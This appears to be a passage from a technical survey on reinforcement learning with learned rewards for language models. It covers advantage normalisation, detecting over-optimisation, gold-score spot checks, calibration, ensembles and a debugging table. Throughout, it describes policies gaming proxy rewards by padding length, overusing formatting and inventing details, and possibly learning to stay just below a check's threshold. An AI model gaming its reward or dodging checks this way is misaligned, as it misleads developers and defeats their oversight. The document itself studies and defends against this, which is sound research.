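| Quality | 48.74% | 52.57% |
| Quality and varied wording | 48.48% | 53.82% |
| Quality and varied meaning | 51.64% | 55.15% |

Removing the division improved all three results by 3.5 to 5.3 percentage points. On a separate creative-writing test, it raised the win rate from 61.1% to 68.1% for the quality reward, but lowered it by a negligible 0.9 points for the reward that included variety of meaning. Answers also became more varied in all three cases. On mathematics problems with a reward of 0 or 1, the division made little difference.

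This pattern fits the argument about noise, although the researchers didn't measure the reward model's error directly. Their loss formula places a KL penalty outside the division. If the penalty's coefficient was above zero, removing the division also changed the penalty's weight, which could explain part of the improvement.

*AlphaBet* (2026) reports a related failure in training GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events. The rewards were scoring rules that give a forecaster the highest average score for stating the true probability. Standardising these rewards made the model's probabilities steadily worse and too extreme, while the accuracy of its top prediction stayed about the same.

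For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the policy samples two forecasts, 70% and 90%. Under the Brier score, the reward is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward | Average standardised advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | −0.4 |
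| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | +0.4 |

The 90% forecast usually scores slightly higher than the less confident one, but it scores much lower when the event doesn't happen. Standardisation makes these differences the same size, so training favours the overconfident forecast.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found a less consistent effect in models that recommend films and books. When the reward for a title was the share of people in a discussion who had suggested it, a title named by one person out of 40 could get the same advantage as one named by all 40. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. A different model, trained with a control on list length, remained stable. In that model, the fractional reward did as well as a 0-or-1 reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation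 improved both. Amplification is therefore a risk with fractional rewards, but it doesn't always make training fail.

### Why checked rewards behave differently

With rewards of 0 and 1, a group is either tied or contains a gap of a full point. If k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation is

s = √(k(G − k)) / G.

For a mixed group of eight, s is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by s changes the relative weights of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) gives a minimum s of 0.24 for mixed groups of up to 16 and notes that continuous rewards have no such minimum. In its simulated control tasks, standardisation hardly changed the results when the spread of rewards was similar across starting positions. Standardisation did worse in one setting of a pendulum task, where it gave positions with almost no variation in reward as much weight as those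 where there was most to learn.

Bay and Yearick show exactly how the division affects checked rewards. Each of the k correct answers gets an advantage of (1 − k/G)/s, and each wrong answer gets −(k/G)/s. Averaging over the group gives

GRPO update = s · (average gradient for correct answers − average gradient for wrong answers),

where each gradient is that of the answer's log-probability. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, has s² in place of s. In large groups s approaches √(p(1 − p)). Under GRPO, a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time therefore has 44% of the weight of one it solves half the time. Under Dr. GRPO, it has 19%.

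Division thus gives relatively more weight to problems that are very hard or very easy for the policy. When the checker is reliable, a rare success on a hard problem is informative, and the extra weight can help. In a simulation with 6,000 problems and groups of eight, Bay and Yearick found that the average success rate on the hardest quarter of problems reached 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. However, each simulated problem had its own parameter, so learning one did not affect the others, whereas in a language model it would.

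This assessment would change if the checker sometimes accepted wrong answers. When the policy almost never solves a problem, many of its apparent successes may be checking errors, and division gives those errors extra weight too.

### Comparing the remedies

Several methods stop small gaps in score from producing full-sized updates. All of them subtract the group's mean. The table shows the first answer's advantage under each method, treating the three groups as the whole batch.

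| Method | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.01, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0 |
| No division (Dr. GRPO) | 0.75 | 0.0075 | 0 |
| Divide by one standard deviation for the batch | 3.0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Divide by the group's, but never by less than 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Discard ties, then divide by the group's (DAPO) | 1.73 | 1.73 | Discarded |

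The simplest choice for a noisy learned reward is not to divide by the standard deviation of the scores. A group whose answers receive nearly equal scores then has little influence on training. But training becomes sensitive to the reward scale again, as it is with RLOO.

**Batch-level division** keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between scores and cancels any multiplier shared by all scores. Li, Jiang and colleagues compared it with group-level division in ten combinations of model and dataset, using their 0-or-1 baseline reward. Group-level division did better in six and batch-level in four, usually by less than half a percentage point. This fits the small effect that the theory predicts for checked rewards. With the fractional reward, the policy improved steadily under batch-level division.

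**A floor on the divisor** lets a developer standardise groups with a clear spread while keeping small gaps small. Alibaba's planner, described in the previous section, uses one for groups in which most answers succeed. For a learned reward, a sensible starting value would be the typical size of the reward model's errors, since smaller differences are mostly noise. The floor is in the same units as the reward, so the developer has to rescale it whenever the scores are rescaled.

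**Filtering** drops uninformative prompts from the update. DAPO discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and samples other prompts until the batch is full. The KL penalty then no longer applies to the discarded prompts. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, filtering learned fastest per step but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The rule does little for continuous scores, because it only discards exact ties and would keep answers whose scores differ by 0.01.

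*RAGEN-2* ranks prompts by reward variance instead and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. It reports better performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and writing code. With a learned reward, though, high variance can come from the reward model's errors as easily as from real differences in quality. The filter would then select the prompts on which the reward model is least reliable, so it makes sense to check the scores on a sample of the selected prompts.

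*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding artificial answers with a reward of 0 to groups in which every real answer is correct. In a group of eight correct answers, adding one artificial failure gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight gives each an advantage of 0.97. The paper warns that a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance. The added zeros make all the real answers more likely without showing which is best.

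### Refreshing the reward

None of these methods can recover a difference that the reward doesn't measure. Discarding the group loses nothing if the answers are equally good, but if they differ in ways that matter to users, the developer needs a reward that scores them differently. A conventional reward model then needs new comparisons between the current policy's answers, and a rubric needs more demanding criteria.

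RACE tries to distinguish the two situations automatically. When the scores in a group are nearly equal, it measures how similar the answers are in wording and meaning. If they are similar, it discards the group. If they vary, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and later trains the rubric writer to separate them. It starts this training when enough groups have high and nearly equal scores, and stops when the rubrics no longer improve.

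After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the method with a fixed schedule. When Chen and colleagues kept the rubric training but updated the policy on every group, the average fell to 70.8. When they replaced the sorting of groups with a simple filter for ties, it fell to 70.9. Filtering and targeted rubric training therefore seem to work best together. The RACE result comes from three runs, but Chen and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier reports, so differences of one or two points are only moderate evidence.

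Chen and colleagues also tested a conventional reward model, Skywork-RM-V2, which scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2 against 49.2% for RACE's rubrics. Yet the policy trained with it averaged only 63.5. This is another case of a more accurate reward model producing a worse policy. They didn't report the model's reward variance, so low variance may not be the reason.

A new rubric can also separate answers more widely without judging them better. RACE rewards a new rubric for widening the gap between two saved answers in the direction that the old rubric preferred. If the old scores were almost equal, that preference may have been accidental, and if they were exactly tied, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determined the direction. About 5% of the saved pairs had gaps below 0.025. A developer can reduce this risk by asking people to compare a sample of the nearly tied answers before training a new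 reward to separate them.

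## Detecting over-optimisation during a run and choosing a correction

A rising proxy reward doesn't show whether training is helping, even when it is measured on held-out prompts. If a policy has learned to end its answers with a list of resources because the list earns an extra half point, it will do the same on new prompts, and the same reward model will overrate those answers too.

To detect over-optimisation during a run, the developer needs a second scorer. Lambert describes a simple version that Anthropic used, which splits the preference data in half and trains a reward model on each half. The policy trains against one model, and both score its outputs. If the scores diverge, the policy is exploiting something specific to the first model. Agreement is weaker evidence that the policy is not over-optimising, because two models can share an error. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models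 fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tended to overrate the same best-of-n winners, while models with a different pretraining seed scored those winners much lower.

### What to log

The most useful curve is the win rate of the policy's current answers against those of the initial policy, as judged by people or by a language model from another family. The judge should see each pair in both orders, because its choice can depend on position. In one of the studies below, two judges chose the same position in both orders for 15% and 17% of pairs. Detecting a drop in the true win rate from 60% to 55% takes about 780 comparisons per checkpoint if the drop is to equal two standard errors, though reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint lowers that number.

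The raw proxy reward is still worth logging, because standardised advantages always average zero and a sigmoid compresses changes in high scores. Plotting the raw score and the win rate against KL divergence, separately for each kind of prompt, shows how far the policy drifted for each improvement.

An increase in answer length does not by itself show over-optimisation. In one experiment described below, a policy's answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens, and much of the extra proxy reward did not reflect better answers. In another, a mathematics policy's answers grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, but they grew almost as much, to 1,049, when the answer key supplied the reward, so the longer reasoning probably reflected real learning.

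Averages also miss the upper tail, which has the most influence on training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared the distributions of standardised proxy and gold scores. The distributions first moved closer together, then apart again at high KL divergence, and the mean scores did not fully capture this mismatch. A simpler check is to log the 99th percentile of the proxy reward and have someone read the highest-scoring answers from each checkpoint.

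When the proxy reward stops rising, the reward variance within each prompt and the share of tied groups help to explain why. If most groups are nearly tied, the rewards probably differ too little between responses for the policy to keep learning from them. If the variance is still large, the KL penalty or the learning rate is a more likely cause.

A program can monitor these curves and stop the run. *EvalStop* (2026) stops training when scores on separate evaluations worsen. It reports 98% precision with 1.5% false alarms on simulated workloads, but real evaluation curves may be messier.

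### Measuring proxy reward that quality doesn't back

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, borrow the economists' word "rent" for proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't support. They put both rewards on one scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation over a fixed set of answers from the supervised models. Then

rent = standardised proxy reward − standardised gold reward

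capture index = 1 − (rise in gold reward) / (rise in proxy reward).

If the proxy reward has risen by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the capture index is 0.4. An index above 1 means the gold reward has fallen below its starting value.

The experiments used policies based on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each policy was trained separately against a proxy reward model built on Qwen and one built on Llama. Both proxies ordered 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Training used RLOO for 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. It did not divide by the standard deviation, and it included a KL penalty in the reward with a coefficient of 0.005. The gold models also scored a tenth of the training answers, only for monitoring.

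At the end, the capture index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies. The gold reward levelled off but barely fell, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Most of these runs therefore wasted optimisation rather than over-optimising in the strict sense. In one run the gold reward peaked at step 370, while the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The index lags because it covers the whole run. If it were computed over only the last hundred steps or so, it would reach 1 as soon as the gold reward went flat.

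Some of this gap can arise without the policy exploiting the proxy. The proxies had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward. If the two rewards were jointly normal and optimisation only selected high-scoring answers, each standard deviation gained in proxy reward would raise the gold reward by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, giving an index of 0.29. The index can be lower, as the early value of 0.07 shows, but 0.4 is less alarming when compared with 0.29 than with zero.

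The two proxies were equally accurate, but the policies trained against them developed very different faults. Wang and colleagues asked the final policies about 300 invented studies, laws, novels and companies. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy made up details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. A general win rate could easily miss either fault, just as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy in GPT-4o, so a run also needs tests for specific faults.

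Wang and colleagues identified faults to probe for by pairing answers to the same prompt that had nearly equal gold reward but very different proxy reward, and having a language model list the differences. They then removed one feature at a time and scored the answer again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the added rent when the Qwen policy was trained against the Qwen proxy, but at most 4% under the Llama proxy.

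### Gold checks inside the training run

A gold scorer can also correct the run while it is going on. Wang and colleagues replaced the reward of a random share p of training answers with

gold reward − F · max(0, rent − τ),

where F is the size of the fine and τ is the 90th percentile of rent among the supervised models' answers. They kept p · F at 1, so that rare checks carried large fines and frequent checks small ones. Because the gold reward had now entered training, they judged the results by the win rate over the supervised policy according to two separate language models. All the runs used the Qwen policy and the Qwen proxy.

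| Condition | Answers checked | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Gold score, no fine | 5% | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Fine of 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Fine of 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Fine of 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Fine of 20, suspicious answers only | 8.2% | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward throughout | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent mild checks worked better than rare severe ones, by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in frequency (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Reward scale explains part of this. An answer whose rent exceeds τ by one point loses 5 points under the mild fine and 50 under the severe one. RLOO doesn't shrink such outliers, so a few fined answers dominated some updates. The most negative advantage was −28.7 at a 2% check rate, compared with −7.5 at 20%.

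More frequent checks also put more gold reward into the training signal, and the experiment tested gold scores without a fine only at 5%. The advantage of checking at 20% could therefore come partly from a better reward. At 2%, the capture index halved while the win rate hardly moved, so a smaller gap between the two rewards does not necessarily mean better answers.

The suspicious answers were those that the main proxy scored far higher than a second proxy did. Targeting them gave the highest win rate of any partial check, but the lead over random 5% checks was within the margin of error, and the method checked more answers than planned. Scores also showed a faint sign of clustering just below the threshold, which might happen if the policy were learning to avoid the check.

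For a run of this size, checking 5% of answers requires about 15,000 gold scores. Collecting that many from people is expensive, but a larger reward model can produce them cheaply, so the method suits a developer who has a better judge that is too slow to score every answer.

### Predicting human gain before training

Some bad rewards can be rejected before any policy trains on them. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start from a set of answers that several people have rated. They compute what would happen to the average rating J if optimisation gave more weight to answers with a high proxy reward r. With weights proportional to e^(tr), the average rating rises by about t · Cov(J, r), and the KL divergence d is about t² · Var(r)/2. Eliminating t gives the first term of their forecast,

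gain in human rating ≈ A · √d + B · d, with A = √2 · Cov(J, r) / (standard deviation of r).

The second coefficient corrects for what happens among the highest-scoring answers. If Z is the standardised proxy reward and J is measured from its mean,

B = E[J · Z²] − ⅔ · E[J · Z] · E[Z³].

Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy. Then A is 0.71, and at a KL divergence of 0.10 nats the first term gives a predicted gain of 0.22. If B is −0.5, the forecast drops to 0.17. Multiplying the proxy reward by a positive constant changes neither A nor B, so a poor forecast suggests a problem with the reward itself rather than its scale.

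Choi and colleagues fitted the coefficients on 30% of the rated items and predicted the rest. For summaries scored by GPT-4o, the gain at 0.10 nats averaged 0.068, and the forecast was off by 0.012, or by 0.017 when it used only the first term. Standard curve-fitting methods did about as well. For B, a second expert rating cut the average error from 0.062 to 0.043.

The forecast covers very little optimisation. Choi and colleagues checked it mainly up to a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, whereas best-of-2 reaches 0.19 and the reinforcement learning runs in earlier sections reached tens or hundreds. A negative B means that returns are starting to diminish, but it doesn't show where the gold reward peaks. When Choi and colleagues trained a real policy with DPO, the gain was about half of what the ideal reweighting would have given, and the ratings in that test came from a second reward model instead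 of people. The method is best used to screen reward models, which requires a few hundred extra ratings.

### Calibration on the policy's own answers

A reward model that is well calibrated before training may become poorly calibrated later, because the policy's answers come to differ from those in the calibration test. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration throughout a run. Their reward comes from a 26-billion-parameter model that estimates the probability that a mathematics solution's final answer is correct. They average this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then apply Platt scaling. Its two parameters are fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models and stay fixed during training.

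The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The answer key was used to label all 25,600 training answers, but only for measurement. For comparison, another run took its reward from the option probabilities of the underlying ordinary language model, with the same prompt and calibration procedure.

| Reward | Calibration error in training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
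|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision reward | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for the whole run, with no sign that the policy was learning to exploit it. The new reward halved the calibration error, but accuracy was only 1.3 points higher than with the ordinary judge (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1). Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that in 57% of groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so a better judge of correctness could make almost no difference there. Some of the improvement in calibration would also have cancelled, because subtracting the group's mean removes any error that all the answers to a prompt share. To help the policy, the reward has to separate right answers from wrong ones better within mixed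 groups, and this separation improved less than calibration did. When one answer in eight was correct, the new reward ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge.

The calibration also did not hold on harder problems. In a separate run on problems that the policy mostly got wrong, the average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. On code, answers with a probability above 0.9 were correct 74% of the time. Refitting on 100 labelled code answers lowered the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090, so it is worth collecting a small batch of new labels for each kind of task. These results come from one seed and one small policy.

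### Wrong scale or wrong reward

With a Bradley-Terry reward model, the same check uses pairs of the policy's current answers. People choose the answer they prefer in each pair, and the developer compares those choices with the gaps between the reward model's scores. This made-up example shows two ways the check can fail.

| Score gap | Implied win rate | Observed, wrong scale | Observed, wrong reward |
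|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 60% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 52% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 41% |

In the third column, answers with a larger score lead still win more often. The scores are twice as large as they should be, and dividing them by 2, or doubling β, corrects the balance between reward and penalty. In the last column, people tend to reject the answers that the reward model scores highest. Multiplying the scores by a positive number can't reverse that order. Raising β would limit the damage, but training would still push the policy towards the wrong answers.

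A biased reward can look like a badly scaled one. If a reward model overrates length, some large reward gaps reflect quality and others reflect only extra text, and the pooled win rates may look like the third column. The developer can tell the two problems apart by fitting the temperature separately to pairs in which the higher-scoring answer is much longer and pairs in which it isn't. If both groups give about the same temperature, the scale is the likely problem. If the temperatures differ a lot, the problem is bias in the reward, and refitting β won't fix it.

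### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

The oldest correction to the reward is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Helping or Herding?* tested this with 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models had almost identical accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of five beat single models, especially when the members had different pretraining seeds, but they didn't end reward hacking because the members often made the same mistake. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became too short, summaries trained for quality became too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

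Later results are less encouraging. In the experiment with gold checks, rewarding each answer with the lower of two proxies' scores lengthened the average answer to 728 tokens and lowered the win rate from 66.6% with no correction to 61.4%. One possible reason is that standardising scores over all prompts doesn't align the two models' scores on any particular prompt, so the minimum may simply come from whichever model tends to score answers to that prompt lower.

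Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual ensemble rules from one formula. They treat the reward of an answer as uncertain and let an imaginary adversary lower it, at a cost for departing from the ensemble's scores. The result is

pessimistic reward = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)] ≈ mean − variance / (2β).

The average runs over the ensemble's members. The formula approaches the mean score as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. The approximation is exact for normally distributed scores. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 3 points and two give it 0. The mean is 2.4 and the variance 1.44. With β = 1, the exact formula gives 1.43 and the approximation gives 1.68. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.16, but the approximation gives −4.8, which is below every member's score.

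The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all the scores doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so the penalty keeps its relative size only if β doubles. Many runs use a β near 0.01, where a variance of 0.25 would produce a penalty of 12.5 points. Hahami and colleagues allow the pessimism coefficient to differ from β, which seems unavoidable in practice. They report no experiments, and the formula can't help when every ensemble member is confidently wrong.

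*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism to best-of-n, by subtracting a penalty that is larger for answers unlike the policy's typical ones. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that more conservative training on a fixed dataset can make reward hacking worse when the policy later trains on its own answers.

### Distrusting advantages that could easily change sign

Ono and colleagues measure how much the reward model would have to change to reverse the sign of an answer's advantage, and with it the direction of the update. They consider changes only to the weight vector that turns an answer's last hidden state h into a score. The smallest such change is

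radius = |advantage| / (distance of h from the group's average h).

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius. Suppose two answers are both at a distance of 2 from the group's average and have advantages of 0.5 and 0.1, so their radii are 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first advantage keeps 60% of its size. The second is multiplied by −1, so the update lowers that answer's probability instead of raising it. The method sets ε at a chosen quantile of the radii in each batch, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't change the multipliers. But this also means that the method reverses a fixed share of the advantages even if the reward model is right about all of them.

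The table gives win rates against reference answers at the end of training, in the synthetic setup from the section on β. The ensemble row uses three smaller reward models and subtracts a multiple of their variance from the reward.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
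| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training had failed. With Qwen on summaries it made no difference, and a method that changes how the reward model is trained did better, at 78.3%. For Pythia, a fairer baseline is ordinary training stopped at 55.8%, before it declined, which reduces SignCert-PO's gain from 39 points to about 4. Ono and colleagues tuned every method with the gold reward.

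Their monitoring supports the explanation. Under ordinary training, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's current answers fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing, while under SignCert-PO it stayed around 60%. The method still depends on the KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO when β was 0.001.

### Fresh labels and a retrained reward model

The methods so far use only the labels that the developer already has. Comparisons of the policy's current answers add information that those labels lack. Wolf and colleagues collected such comparisons in four rounds, each time using 1,000 instructions, then retraining the reward model and training the policy again with PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labellers.

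In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, but it also used four times as much data. A reward model trained only on the latest round's comparisons also prevented the collapse with no more data than in the first round, which is better evidence that fresh labels help. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

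Restarting each round from the supervised model worked most reliably. Policies that continued from the previous round kept their faults and reduced variety, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Averaging the weights of the old and new policies helped, but didn't rescue the runs that had over-optimised badly. A developer who finds over-optimisation late should therefore go back to an earlier checkpoint before training on the new reward. The new reward model will have its own scale, so its temperature and β will need refitting.

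### From symptom to remedy

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) has a debugging guide for checked rewards that lists symptoms and a first test for each. The table does the same for learned rewards.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence overshoots after a change of reward model, and larger score gaps still win more often | Wrong scale: scores too large for β | The fitted temperature is above 1 and similar for long and short answers | Refit the temperature, then β |
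| KL divergence stays near zero although scores within prompts vary widely | Wrong scale: scores too small for β | A short run with a lower β raises both the proxy reward and the win rate | Lower β |
| One kind of prompt drifts much further than the rest | Wrong scale on that kind of prompt | Its fitted temperature differs from the others | Fit a separate temperature for it |
| Proxy reward rises while the independent win rate falls | Wrong reward | On current pairs, large score gaps no longer predict people's choices | Return to the best checkpoint, label current answers and retrain the reward model |
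| Answers grow longer and the win rate doesn't improve | Wrong reward: length bias | Cutting padding lowers the proxy reward but not the judge's preference | Correct the scores for length, or add comparisons matched for length |
| The average score is steady but the top 1% climbs | Wrong reward: a rare exploit | People read the highest-scoring answers and find a shared trick | Bound the reward and add those answers to the comparisons |
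| Proxy reward is flat and most groups are nearly tied | The reward no longer separates the answers | People compare tied answers and still have clear preferences | Collect new comparisons or write stricter criteria |
| One reward rises while another falls | One reward varies more and dominates the sum | Its correlation with the advantage is close to 1 | Rebalance the rewards by their spread within each prompt |
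| Everything collapses within a few steps | A numerical fault | A slower, repeatable implementation doesn't collapse | Fix the implementation before changing the reward |
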